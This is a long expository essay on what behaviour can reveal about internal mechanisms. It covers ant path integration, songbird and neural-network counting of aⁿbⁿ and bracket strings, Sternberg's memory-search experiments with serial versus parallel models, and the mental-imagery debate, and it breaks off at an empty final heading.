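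### A finite and inaccurate ant

No ant can walk for ever. With normal strides of about 13 millimetres, 10 metres takes roughly 750 strides. If an ant can manage *N* steps out and always finds its way back, the argument establishes that it has at least *N* + 1 different states, but not what would happen after another step. Extending the result to all the natural numbers requires assuming that the ant would go on in the same way if it lived long enough and never tired. Engineers make a similar assumption about machines that will eventually break.

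Real ants also make mistakes. In *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, Sommer and Wehner (2003) studied how the precision of an ant's distance estimate depends on the distance by training ants to feeders at different distances. Pisokas and Hennig analysed earlier data from ants whose nest was 12 metres away. The line they fitted gives an average error of about 1.1 metres for ants released without delay. So we cannot tell from a single ant's search whether it took 750 strides or 751.

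One could still compare averages, and say that two histories lead to different states if they make some later behaviour even slightly more or less likely. But if the errors follow a bell curve, a good chance of detecting a one-stride difference would require roughly 200,000 ants in each group.

Distances that nobody can tell apart cannot all be treated as the same state. If 10 metres is indistinguishable from 10.2, and 10.2 from 10.4, and so on, merging each pair would merge every distance, including those that are easy to distinguish. The behaviour is therefore evidence for a quantity that grows as the ant walks out and shrinks as it walks back. The further assumption that this quantity has a separate value for every stride may well be false, especially since the ant's measure depends on the length of its strides as well as their number.

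### Which theory is the simplest?

Piantadosi and Gallistel present their criterion as an objective way to find the best theory of a physical system. The ideal ant in the channel shows how such a criterion could work. A theory in which the ant registers only whether its distance is odd or even is very simple but does not predict where the ant will search. The theory with two tallies predicts this perfectly, but it distinguishes (7, 3) from (4, 0), a difference that never matters. A theory in which the ant registers only its distance predicts the search just as well without making that distinction.

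The distance theory is simpler than the two-tally theory because each pair of tallies determines a distance, and many pairs give the same one. Counting states would not show this, since both theories have infinitely many. In general, any machine that produces the behaviour maps onto the minimal one. This is true whatever language is used to describe the machines, so in this sense "simplest" is objective.

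People often also call a theory simple when it has a short description, and this kind of simplicity does depend on the language. Cartesian addition is easy to write down if "east" and "north" are basic terms, but the polar rule might be shorter in a language whose basic terms are distances and directions. Mathematicians have proved that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, whatever one is describing. The choice of language may therefore matter little for theories that take up many pages, but it can still determine which of two one-line rules is shorter.

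The two kinds of simplicity can also conflict. Suppose an ant's memory works for 30,000 strides and then fails. The minimal machine for everything the ant does must include the failure, and it has a finite number of states. "Add one at each step" is a shorter description but makes wrong predictions beyond 30,000 strides. Anyone who wants a maximally predictive theory has to include the failure or explain why it should be excluded from the behaviour being modelled. The inferred structure is the natural numbers only if the failure is excluded.

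### How the ant's memory fades

The proof doesn't identify the mechanism, but behaviour can still provide evidence against particular mechanisms. Many models of path integration store the home vector in a *bump attractor*, a network that can be pictured as a line of nerve cells, where each cell excites its neighbours and inhibits cells further away. This produces a single peak of activity, the bump, which stays in place until an input moves it. If the input is the ant's speed, the bump's position can represent the distance travelled.

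A bump that moves one place for each step has the structure the proof requires. It would also have to hold its position for a long time. *Cataglyphis* ants normally forage for at most an hour, but ants that experimenters caught at a feeder and kept in a dark box could still use their home vector many hours later. Pisokas and Hennig compared simulations of bump attractors with the way this memory fades.

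In the simulations, random activity in the cells makes the bump drift, so the average error grows at a constant rate. The ants' error also grew at a roughly constant rate, but by only 3.4 centimetres an hour, or about 80 centimetres a day. Larger networks drift more slowly, and Pisokas and Hennig calculated that a single network would need about 47,000 units to be as stable as the ants. The central complex of a fruit fly has at most about 5,000 nerve cells, and an insect may need 8 or 16 such networks.

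The figure of 47,000 units is extrapolated from a curve and may be far too low. The curve predicts that drift would disappear entirely at about 47,400 units, but Pisokas and Hennig also state that drift is inversely proportional to the number of cells, which would mean that no finite network is free of drift. With a more realistic curve, the bump attractor would probably need even more units.

A smaller network could work if its cells were slower. With 256 cells, each would need a time constant (roughly, how long it takes to respond to a change) of about 17 hours, far longer than that of a typical nerve cell. Some mammalian cells can keep firing at a steady rate after a stimulus ends, and simulated networks of only 256 such cells were stable enough. But researchers have seen this kind of firing only in brain tissue outside the body, under unnatural conditions, and nobody knows whether insects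 have such cells.

In his answer to Schwanitz, Pisokas agreed that these cells could solve the model's size problem. But a drifting bump would still be as likely to move away from the nest as towards it, he pointed out, so some ants should walk too far and others not far enough. But the longer the ants had waited, the shorter the distance they typically walked, and the decline accelerated. When Pisokas and Hennig built a bias into the connections, the bump drifted in one direction, but at a constant speed. They also simulated a whole animal that used bump attractors to get home. Its sense of direction faded about as fast as its sense of distance, whereas real ants lose their sense of distance faster.

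Pisokas and Hennig conclude that they have falsified the bump-attractor hypothesis for this memory. That seems a little too strong, because it assumes that a shorter walk reflects a shrinking memory. They argue that the ants had not lost motivation, because the ants kept searching for the nest. But an ant might also start searching earlier because its estimate has become less certain, even if the estimate has not shrunk.

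The cooling experiment provides independent evidence, though from a different species. A memory held as activity circulating through a network should not survive half an hour of cold that disrupts that activity. Yet the ants kept their sense of direction and part of their sense of distance. Pisokas and colleagues therefore suggest that the memory depends on a molecular process that nerve activity can change.

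### Representation and symbols

In *The Organization of Learning* (1990), Gallistel had already proposed that a brain represents some aspect of the world when there is a "functioning isomorphism" between the two. This means that some process in the brain has the same formal structure as that aspect of the world, and that the animal's behaviour is adapted to the world because of this match. The ant's states, for example, when suitably merged, combine in the same way as displacements across the desert, and this gets it home. On this definition, proving that the ant has the structure establishes most of what is needed to prove that it represents its position.

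Others want more evidence before they call a state a representation. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* raises the same worry as the triviality arguments, that mappings are too easy to find. The mapping in the reconstruction above is less arbitrary, because a state's label depends on the journeys that lead to it. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise two recent papers on what evidence should count. John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that researchers often gain nothing by calling a brain state a representation rather than just a cause that mediates between input and behaviour. They think the evidence should include how later stages of processing use the state. Kenneth Aizawa argues that scientists can also justify representations as they justify other unseen states, as the best explanation of the behaviour, and that some researchers have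 overlooked this source of evidence.

Piantadosi and Gallistel's argument has a stronger form than Aizawa's, because any rival explanation consistent with its premises must also include the structure. However, one premise in the reconstruction is that the ant would search in the right place after any journey. Researchers must infer this from a limited number of ants and distances, so the conclusion is no more certain than that inference.

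In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Gallistel and Adam Philip King also argued that brains need a read/write memory like a computer's to store such information. Such a memory holds symbols, physical items that carry a value, at addresses where different computations can access them later. Path integration is one of their main examples. They doubt that changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, could provide such a memory, although most neuroscientists believe the brain learns through these changes.

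The proof does not support this further claim, because it requires only that the ant's state lasts until the next step and that the next step changes it correctly. The mechanical odometer in an old car meets both requirements. Its wheels hold a number and advance it by one, but no other part of the car can look up the number, use it in a calculation or replace it with another.

Insects can do more than an odometer can. *The internal maps of insects* explains that ants and bees also remember the vector from the nest to a feeder. Bees can communicate this vector to one another by dancing. An ant forced to detour on its way to a known feeder then walks straight to the feeder from the end of the detour, along a path it has never taken before. Suppose the feeder is 10 metres north of the nest and the detour leaves the ant 6 metres east and 4 metres north of the nest. The ant then has to walk 6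 metres west and 6 metres north, which it can work out by subtracting its current position from the feeder's. So the ant seems to combine a stored vector with a changing one, and this is better evidence for Gallistel's kind of memory than the walk home is.

But an artificial neural network can also produce such shortcuts. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) designed one that combines path integration with a bank of separate memories. A second network, which models the insect's motivation, determines which memory is active. They proposed this design as an alternative to the idea that insects have an overall map of their surroundings. One could describe the motivation network as looking up a memory at an address, or as letting one group of cells suppress the others. The insects' behaviour is consistent with both descriptions.

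The evidence for a molecular memory doesn't decide the matter either. Gallistel has suggested that the brain may store numbers in molecules inside its cells, which would fit the cooling results. But synapses also change through molecular processes, and the cooling experiments don't show where in the cell the relevant molecules are.

### Behaviour first, then the brain

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* also gives priority to behaviour, but argues from the record of neuroscience instead of from a theorem. Krakauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor running three classic video games. Jonas and Kording could check the results because the chip's design was already known, and the methods failed to explain how the chip worked. Similarly, scientists know all the nerve cells and connections of the roundworm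 *C. elegans* but still cannot fully explain its behaviour.

Krakauer and colleagues also discuss *mirror neurons*, cells in a monkey's brain that fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual do so. Some researchers concluded that these cells enable the monkey to understand what the other is trying to do, but the experiments did not include a separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything. In the ant research, the displacement experiments provide such a test by showing that the ant has a home vector. Anyone who claims that certain cells store that vector can rely on this evidence.

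In one respect, Krakauer and colleagues expect more from behaviour than the proof provides. They think careful experiments can break a behaviour down into component processes and reveal the algorithms behind them. For example, the experiment with stilts separated the number of strides from the distance walked, which normally go together, and so showed that the ants' measure of distance depends on their strides. No theorem about the behaviour of normal ants could have shown this.

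Both papers also leave work for biologists. Krakauer and colleagues use interventions on the brain to test which parts cause a behaviour, and what biologists learn about those parts can then improve the account of the algorithm. Piantadosi and Gallistel suggest looking for biological structures that have the required form and are physically plausible, given factors such as storage density, stability and energy use. A bump attractor has the required form, but it failed because an insect's brain has few cells and because ants' walks get shorter after days in a dark box.

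## Counting strings: songbirds and recurrent networks

An ideal ant in a channel gets home by taking as many steps back as it took out. Researchers have set animals and neural networks a similar problem with strings of sounds or symbols. In the pattern aⁿbⁿ, a run of a's comes before an equally long run of b's, as in ab, aabb and aaabbb. A system recognises the pattern if it accepts all such strings and rejects all others, including aab and abab.

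No machine with a fixed number of states can do this for every *n*. It would need a different state for each number of a's, for the same reason that the ant needs a different state for each number of steps out. A machine with 1,000 states therefore ends up in the same state after at least two different numbers of a's between 1 and 1,001. If both are followed by the number of b's that is right for one of them, the machine will give the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers will be wrong.

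If *n* never exceeds 4, ten states are enough. Five record how many a's have appeared (0 to 4), four record how many b's remain once the b's have begun (0 to 3), and one is for strings that have broken the pattern.

Several structures could distinguish correct strings from incorrect ones up to *n* = 4. A *finite list* could contain the four correct strings. A *counter* could add one for each a and subtract one for each b, and the string would be correct if the count ended at zero and no a came after a b. A *stack*, a pile in which only the top item is accessible, could gain an item for each a and lose one for each b. The counter and the stack would also work for larger *n*, given enough room. Because the items on this stack are all alike, the stack records only a count.

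Linguists care about this pattern because sentences can contain other sentences. In "the dog the cat scratched barked", "the cat scratched" sits inside "the dog barked", so two nouns come before their two verbs. A *finite-state grammar*, which corresponds to a machine with a fixed number of states, can produce (ab)ⁿ (ab, abab, ababab and so on). Producing aⁿbⁿ for every *n* requires at least a *context-free grammar*, which can put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind.

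### Monkeys and songbirds

In *Computational Constraints on Syntactic Processing in a Nonhuman Primate*, Fitch and Hauser (2004) tested cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, on both patterns. A woman spoke the A syllables and a man spoke the B syllables. One group of ten monkeys heard 20 minutes of alternating strings (ABAB and ABABAB), and another group heard AABB and AAABBB. The next day, each monkey heard four new strings with the familiar pattern and four with the other pattern, while a camera recorded whether it turned towards the loudspeaker.

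Monkeys accustomed to alternating strings turned towards 72% of the strings that broke the pattern and 34% of those that followed it. For monkeys accustomed to AⁿBⁿ, the figures were 29% and 31%. Students who heard the same strings classified 93% of them correctly for the alternating pattern and 85% for AⁿBⁿ. Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins cannot spontaneously learn the more complex kind of grammar. They acknowledged that success by the monkeys would have been harder to interpret, since a memorised list can always match a limited set of strings.

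But the tamarins' failure is also hard to interpret. Every string that broke one pattern followed the other, so a listener could have passed by noticing only that the voice changed once in AABB and three times in ABAB. Perruchet and Rey, in *Does the mastery of center-embedded linguistic structures distinguish humans from nonhuman primates?*, repeated the human experiment and found that people succeeded without using the embedded structure. The tamarins' failure doesn't show that they cannot count or embed, because the test required neither. They could evidently hear the difference between the patterns, since the group familiarised with alternating strings reacted to it.

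Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006), in *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, used food rewards to train 11 starlings to respond to the pattern AABB and not to ABAB, or the reverse. Each A was one of eight "rattles" from a starling's song, and each B was one of eight "warbles". Nine birds learned the task, after an average of about 30,000 trials. The researchers then tested the first four birds to reach stable performance. They measured success by d′, a score of how well an animal's responses separate two kinds of stimuli, where 0 is chance.

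The birds distinguished new strings built from the same sounds, so they had not just memorised the old ones. They had trained only on strings of four sounds, but they also distinguished AAABBB from ABABAB (average d′ = 1.37) and AAAABBBB from ABABABAB (average d′ = 1.27).

Gentner and colleagues also tested strings with unequal runs, such as ABBB and AAABB. A bird that checked only for A's followed by B's should treat these like AⁿBⁿ, but the starlings responded differently to them. This is the experiment's best evidence for counting, though it is incomplete. The responses to all four unequal patterns differed from those to AABB and AAAABBBB, but the paper lists only three as differing from AAABBB, omitting AABBB. The researchers acknowledged that a finite-state grammar, "however heavily contrived", might still explain the results. For strings this short, such a grammar need not be very contrived,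 since the ten-state machine above simply counts to four.

van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures*, ran a similar experiment with eight zebra finches and added a test with new types of sound. All eight had learned to distinguish AABB from ABAB, and could do so with unfamiliar examples of the same types. But when both types changed, seven had to learn the task again. They had apparently learned something about how particular sounds combine, not an abstract pattern.

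The researchers then gave four of the finches unrewarded test strings. The table shows how often each bird responded, out of 30 presentations, averaged over two rounds:

| | Bird 570 | Bird 574 | Bird 583 | Bird 602 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern rewarded in training | AABB | AABB | ABAB | ABAB |
| AABB | 28 | 24.5 | 0 | 3 |
| ABAB | 1.5 | 1 | 22 | 25 |
| AAABBB | 17.5 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
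| AAAABBBB | 14 | 21 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AAAA | 22.5 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| BBBB | 0 | 23 | 25 | 22 |
| BAAB | 8.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Rule that fits best | starts with AA | ends with BB | contains AA | contains AA |

Only bird 574 had coped with new types of sound, so it had learned something abstract. But it responded to BBBB almost as often as to AABB, which a bird that matched the number of A's and B's would not do. The other three birds' choices also fit rules about a single pair of neighbouring sounds.

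All three rules give the right answer for AAABBB, AAAABBBB and every longer string of this form. Success on longer strings is therefore evidence of counting only if the test also includes strings that nearly fit this pattern.

van Heijningen and colleagues also questioned the starling results. If a starling attends only to the first two sounds, it should distinguish AAAA from ABBA as well as it distinguishes AABB from ABAB. The starlings' average d′ was lower for AAAA and ABBA, and Gentner and colleagues took this as evidence against the rule. But it was still 0.99, well above chance, and an average can hide differences between birds. Suppose two of four birds attend only to the beginning of a string and two only to the end. All four might distinguish AABB from ABAB with a d′ of 2. Only the two that attend to the beginning would distinguish AAAA from ABBA, so the average would fall to 1 even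 though every bird uses a simple rule.

Individual results could settle whether this happened, but the finch researchers report in *Reply to Gentner et al* (ten Cate, van Heijningen and Zuidema, 2010) that the starling researchers refused to share them. The unequal strings are still evidence against a rule about the first two sounds, because that rule would treat AAABB just like AAABBB, but nobody has shown that the starlings used a rule that would work for every *n*.

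### Networks that count

Neural networks can take much longer tests than birds. A *recurrent network* reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) compared two standard types, the LSTM and the GRU, which many people then considered almost interchangeable.

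The two types update their memory differently. In simplified form, each number in an LSTM's memory changes by the rule

new value = *f* × old value + *i* × proposed change,

where *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change lies between −1 and 1. If *f* and *i* are both 1, a proposed change of 1 raises the value by one, and a proposed change of −1 lowers it by one. The value can keep growing, so it can serve as a counter. A GRU instead uses

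new value = *z* × old value + (1 − *z*) × proposed value,

which is a weighted average. The proposed value lies between −1 and 1, so the result does too. A GRU can count only by squeezing all the numbers into this range, and with limited precision it eventually cannot tell them apart.

Weiss and colleagues trained small LSTM and GRU networks on aⁿbⁿ with *n* up to 100. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to *n* = 256, after which it began to reject aⁿbⁿ and accept strings with one b too many. The GRU accepted correct strings up to *n* = 198, but it also accepted strings with one extra b from *n* = 39 and strings with two from *n* = 98. A test with only correct strings would have made the GRU look like a good counter well beyond its training range.

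They also trained networks on strings of the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ with *n* up to 50, a language that requires two counters. The LSTM was right up to *n* = 100. The GRU went wrong much earlier, accepting a string of 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's.

The LSTM's errors suggest that it counts slightly inaccurately. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a value that rises by 0.99 at each a and falls by 0.98 at each b. After 100 of each, the value would be 1 instead of 0, and an extra b would bring it close to 0. Plots of the LSTM's memory fit this explanation. Some values rose and fell steadily during the a's and b's respectively, even for a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's that the network got wrong. The GRU's values showed no such clear pattern.

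A network may not use a value to count, even if that value rises and falls with the count. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by intervening on networks that saw between 1 and 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. In one LSTM, two values followed the count closely. The researchers copied both from one run into another, and in only 40% of cases the network behaved as if the count had changed.

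Interventions on combinations of many values worked much better. They indicated that both LSTMs and GRUs kept one count, which went up during the first phase and down during the second. Separate counts of symbols and responses would have produced the same answers. In a variant of the task where symbols and responses looked the same, the result depended on the kinds of combination that Grant and colleagues allowed. With a more flexible mapping, the GRUs fitted both the one-count and two-count accounts more than 95% of the time, since the single count is the difference between the two separate counts. So even an intervention may not identify the algorithm if the mapping is too flexible.

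Grant and colleagues also studied two-layer transformers, which solved the task without keeping a running count. When the researchers replaced the state at the latest symbol with one from another run, the transformer's responses did not change. At each step, the transformer recomputed the count from all the symbols and responses so far. This is compatible with the argument that different counts require different states, because a transformer's full state includes the earlier symbols.

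*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) found that traditional recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, easily count beyond their training range, while most modern recurrent designs do worse. Transformers could do so only when given signals marking each symbol's position. According to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), researchers have since improved transformers on long strings by using better position signals, adding stacks and building recurrent variants, but the best results were only 75.1% for duplicating a string and 64.5% for adding binary numbers.

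The difficulty may come partly from what training rewards. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) took recurrent networks that already handled aⁿbⁿ perfectly and continued to optimise them. An evolutionary search that rewarded only accurate predictions produced a network that predicted the training strings 2.8% better than the true rule did, but predicted a more complete set of strings 13% worse. Ordinary training also made perfect networks worse. When the search also penalised the length of the network's description, it kept a solution within 0.1% of the best possible score. A finite set of strings can thus favour the wrong machine unless there is also a preference for simple machines. Piantadosi and Gallistel's argument about the ant similarly needs a criterion of simplicity.

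### Counter or stack

Behaviour on aⁿbⁿ cannot distinguish a counter from a stack of identical items, however long the strings are. Strings with two kinds of brackets can tell a counter from a stack if each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open, so that ([]) is correct and ([)] is not. Twenty opening brackets can form 2²⁰, or about a million, different sequences. Each requires a different sequence of closing brackets, so the machine must be in a different state after each.

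A counter that changes by at most one per symbol has only 41 possible values after 20 symbols, from −20 to 20. To distinguish a million histories, the rest of the machine would need more than 25,000 states. Each further bracket doubles the number of histories but adds only two possible counter values. So no fixed number of counters and other states can distinguish every history as the strings get longer, whereas a stack can store the brackets in order. Weiss and colleagues describe the same limit for strings that mirror themselves around a central marker.

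In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), Liao, Brecht and colleagues taught two carrion crows to peck brackets on a screen in the orders {()} and {[]}. They then showed the crows a new combination, round and square brackets, and rewarded any order. The crows produced nested orders such as ([]) in 80 of 212 trials and crossed orders such as ([)] in 38. Separate counters for the two kinds of brackets would allow both nested and crossed orders. With three pairs of brackets, 43% of the responses were nested and about 1% were crossed.

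The preference for nesting is evidence that the crows linked matching brackets and did not just peck all the opening ones first, but it doesn't require a stack. The closing brackets had a border around them, which the psychologist Arnaud Rey told Scientific American could have taught the birds which symbols come last. A crow that had also learned which brackets go together could peck the opening ones, then the partner of the last opening one, then whatever was left. This always gives a nested order with two pairs, but with three it doesn't determine the order of the last two brackets, and more than half of the crows' responses were neither nested nor crossed.

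The same ambiguity arises in research on transformers. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained small transformers on strings with up to six kinds of brackets. Each kind had to balance separately, so ([)] was correct. They then trained *probes*, simple programs that estimate a quantity from a network's internal values, and these could recover the number of open brackets of each kind. They call this a stack-like representation, but one counter for each kind of bracket would hold the same numbers and would be enough for the task.

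Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, removed information about the number of open brackets from the network's final internal values. The share of strings the network handled without any mistake fell to nearly zero, while removing random information had no effect. So the output depends on the number of open brackets. But the intervention came after the network had finished its internal computation, so it could not show how the network computed that number. It also did not test for a stack that stores the order of different brackets.

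A system that does store the order of the brackets can hold the whole stack in a single number. Adding a round bracket means dividing the number by 4 and adding ¼, and adding a square one means dividing by 4 and adding ¾. Starting from 0, a round bracket gives 0.25, and a square one after it gives 0.8125. Any value of at least 0.75 means the top bracket is square, so 0.8125 has a square bracket on top, and reversing the last step removes it and gives 0.25 again. Weiss and colleagues calculate that a number in the usual 32-bit format has room for about 15 items, so a network that used this method would fail on deeper nesting.

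## Memory search and mental images in people

The mistakes that birds and networks made with strings gave clues to how they worked, but people make almost no mistakes in many easy tasks, so psychologists measure how long they take to answer. In the 1960s Saul Sternberg, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, used response times to infer how people search a short list in memory. Psychologists still disagree about his conclusion. A similar disagreement about mental images led John Anderson to argue in 1978 that behaviour alone cannot show what form those images take.

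### Thirty-eight milliseconds per digit

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed eight students lists of one to six digits, one digit at a time. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The students pulled one lever if the test digit had been on the list and another if it had not. They pulled the wrong lever in only 1.3% of trials.

Each extra digit on the list added an average of 37.9 milliseconds to the response time. The fitted line gives about 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six, and it accounts for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. In a second experiment, six students used the same list of one, two or four digits for 180 trials in a row. Each extra digit added 38.3 milliseconds, so practice with a particular list did not make the search faster.

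Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with each remembered digit in turn, which psychologists call a *serial* search, and that they continue to the end of the list even after finding a match. A person who stopped at the match would need an average of 3.5 comparisons to find a digit on a list of six, but all six to establish that a digit was missing. The line for "yes" answers would then be half as steep as the line for "no" answers. But the two lines were about equally steep for lists of two to six digits.

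Sternberg pointed out that such an *exhaustive* search could save time if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the comparisons. For example, if a check took 100 milliseconds, six comparisons followed by a single check would take 328 milliseconds. Checking after every comparison and stopping at the match would take 483 milliseconds on average.

The students searched their memory at 25 to 30 digits per second, about four times as fast as people can say digits to themselves. The search therefore cannot have been the silent rehearsal that the students reported. Their answers and reports would not have revealed a process this fast.

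Sternberg also considered *parallel* searches, in which all the comparisons begin at once. If every comparison took the same fixed time, longer lists would take no extra time. If the durations varied and the person waited for the slowest comparison, longer lists would take more time, because the slowest of six comparisons usually takes longer than the slowest of two. But there is a mathematical limit to how quickly this delay can grow with the length of the list, and the students' times grew faster. The limit applies only if the comparisons are independent and each runs as fast on a long list as on a short one.

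### The same line from a parallel search

A parallel search can produce Sternberg's straight line if its comparisons share a limited capacity. Suppose one comparison takes 38 milliseconds at full capacity. With four digits, each comparison gets a quarter of the capacity and takes four times as long, so all four end together after 152 milliseconds. Four comparisons made one after another, each at full capacity, would take the same total time.

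The table gives the average time for all the comparisons, in milliseconds:

| Digits on the list | One at a time | All at once, each at full speed | All at once, sharing capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 57 | 76 |
| 4 | 152 | 79 | 152 |
| 6 | 228 | 93 | 228 |

The full-speed column assumes that the durations vary randomly in the same way as the time until a radioactive atom decays. Sternberg's data rule out the predictions in this column but not those in the last one.

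If the comparisons share capacity evenly and all end together, a person who stops at the match saves no time. "Yes" and "no" answers then slow down equally even without an exhaustive search, so the equal slowing is not evidence for one either.

A parallel search can imitate a serial one even when comparisons vary in duration, as they would in a real brain. Suppose the durations vary as in the full-speed column and, whenever one comparison ends, the others take over its share of the capacity. One comparison then ends every 38 milliseconds on average. The total time has the same average and spread as in a serial search with the same kind of variation, so even a complete record of response times would not distinguish the two.

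In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) recounts how he and others worked out such imitations around 1970 and later proved that large classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent. He concluded that a rising line is evidence of limited capacity, whatever the order of the comparisons. A flat line is more informative, because a serial search could produce one only by making each comparison faster in exact proportion to the length of the list, which is hard to believe.

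Some researchers kept the serial account because it seemed simpler, but Townsend argued that it may not be. With practice, some searches become almost as fast for many items as for few. A parallel search that gains capacity explains this with a smaller change than a serial search that becomes parallel. Townsend also warned that researchers who agree to call a search serial for convenience soon come to treat this label as fact.

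Another test uses displays in which every item is a target. A serial search that stops at the first match needs only one comparison, so adding targets should not change its time. Many parallel searches should get faster, because any of the comparisons can finish first and end the search. According to Townsend, such experiments with visual displays have mostly favoured parallel search. If people do not get faster, the search could be either serial or parallel. In a parallel search with shared capacity and two targets, each comparison runs at half speed, and the first to finish can still take 38 milliseconds on average.

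### Two comparisons, each fast or slow

Townsend and Nozawa (1995) developed a test that keeps the number of items the same, so that limited capacity no longer confuses the result. The experimenter finds a way to make each of two comparisons either fast or slow, and measures response times for all four combinations. Suppose a fast comparison needs 40 milliseconds at full capacity, a slow one needs 70, and everything else takes 400. If the person must complete both comparisons before answering, the response times are:

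| Type of search | Both fast | One slow | Both slow | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 480 | 510 | 540 | 0 |
| Both at once, each at full speed | 440 | 470 | 470 | −30 |
| Both at once, each at half speed | 480 | 540 | 540 | −60 |

The *interaction contrast* in the last column is the time added by slowing one comparison when the other is slow, minus the time added when the other is fast. In a serial search, slowing a comparison always adds 30 milliseconds, so the contrast is zero. In these parallel searches, the slower comparison determines the response time, so slowing one comparison adds time only when the other is fast. The contrast is therefore negative, with or without a limit on capacity.

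Townsend and Nozawa extended this from averages to whole distributions of response times. Let *S*(*t*) be the proportion of trials in which the person has not yet answered at time *t*. The contrast at that moment is

*S*(both slow) − *S*(first slow) − *S*(second slow) + *S*(both fast).

Between 480 and 510 milliseconds in the serial example, only the trials with two fast comparisons have ended, so the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Between 510 and 540 milliseconds, only the trials with two slow comparisons are still running, so the contrast is +1. With realistic variation, the curve for a serial search dips below zero and then rises above it, with equal areas below and above, while the curve for a parallel search stays below zero. Neither shape depends on a particular distribution of comparison times.

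They depend on two assumptions, which Gondan, in *Interaction contrasts for choice responses*, describes as fairly weak. *Selective influence* means that slowing one comparison has no effect on the other. *Stochastic ordering* means that, at every moment, a slow comparison is no more likely to have ended than a fast one.

The parallel search that passes on unused capacity violates selective influence. Its two comparisons run at half speed until one ends, and the other then continues at full speed. Two fast comparisons take 80 milliseconds and two slow ones take 140. With one of each, the fast comparison ends after 80 milliseconds. By then the slow one has done 40 of its 70 milliseconds of work, and it finishes the remaining 30 at full speed, after 110 milliseconds in total. The response times are 480, 510 and 540 milliseconds, the same as in the serial search. The whole curve is also the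 same, because the total work is the same and no capacity is ever idle.

A zero contrast is therefore evidence for a serial search only if researchers can rule out this kind of sharing. Zhang, Yang and Kujala (2018) point out in *Testing Selective Influence Directly Using Trackball Movement Tasks* that researchers usually cannot test selective influence, and that the ordering of response times is only indirect evidence for it. They tested it directly, using tasks in which people move a trackball.

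Psychologists in Belgrade applied the factorial method to a task like Sternberg's. Five people memorised pairs of invented words, such as MAL and NAM, and then decided whether a target word was in the pair. The researchers slowed a comparison by making the memorised word sound similar to the target. They analysed the trials in which the target was not in the pair, because a correct "no" requires comparing it with both words.

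The target came either 0.7 or 2 seconds after the words. One person's curves had the serial shape at both delays, and another's had the parallel shape at both. The other three switched from the serial shape at the short delay to the parallel shape at the long one, although one of them fitted the serial curve poorly. If the researchers had averaged the data from all five people, they would have concluded that the search was serial. At two seconds, the delay Sternberg used, four of the five appeared to search in parallel. But they had only two words to search and may have searched longer lists differently.

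The factorial experiments removed the problem of limited capacity, but comparisons might still share that capacity flexibly. The experiments also did not end the dispute about memory search. Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and still considered serial, exhaustive search the best explanation, according to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*. Indiana University's *short term processing*, a page about research in Townsend's laboratory, describes serial and parallel models that both fit the data well under particular assumptions.

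### Turning an image in the mind

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional objects and asked whether the two objects had the same shape. When the shapes were the same, the time people took to recognise the match increased linearly with the angle between the objects. It made little difference whether one object was turned within the plane of the picture or in depth. Many psychologists concluded that people rotate a mental image of one object, through the positions in between, until it lines up with the other.

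The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* explains that "mental image" can refer either to an experience that resembles seeing or to a picture-like representation that may underlie the experience. The dispute was about the representation, and hardly anyone in it denied the experience.

In a picture-like theory, the mind stores something like a grid of filled and empty points. Stephen Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz wrote a computer simulation that represented images this way and rotated them in small steps. In a sentence-like theory, the mind stores *propositions*, which are statements that can be true or false, for example that a shape has a loop to the right of a vertical line. Propositions are more abstract than the words of any language, so an English and a French sentence could express the same one.

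Kosslyn and James Pomerantz argued that propositions explain mental rotation badly. Turning a description upside down should be easier than turning it by 45 degrees, because one only has to swap "left" with "right" and "above" with "below". Yet people take longer to turn an image by 180 degrees than by 45.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, replied that the picture theory alone does not explain this result either. A computer can rotate a grid by 180 degrees in one operation as easily as by one degree. The simulation takes longer for larger angles only because its designers made it rotate images in small steps, and a theory of propositions can include the same restriction.

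Anderson made a similar point about Kosslyn's finding that people take longer to check a detail of an object when they imagine the object as small. Kosslyn proposed that mental images have a limited resolution, like a grainy photograph. But people might equally well bring fewer propositions to mind when they imagine something small. Anderson thought each explanation added an assumption that its theory did not imply.

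### How one theory can copy another

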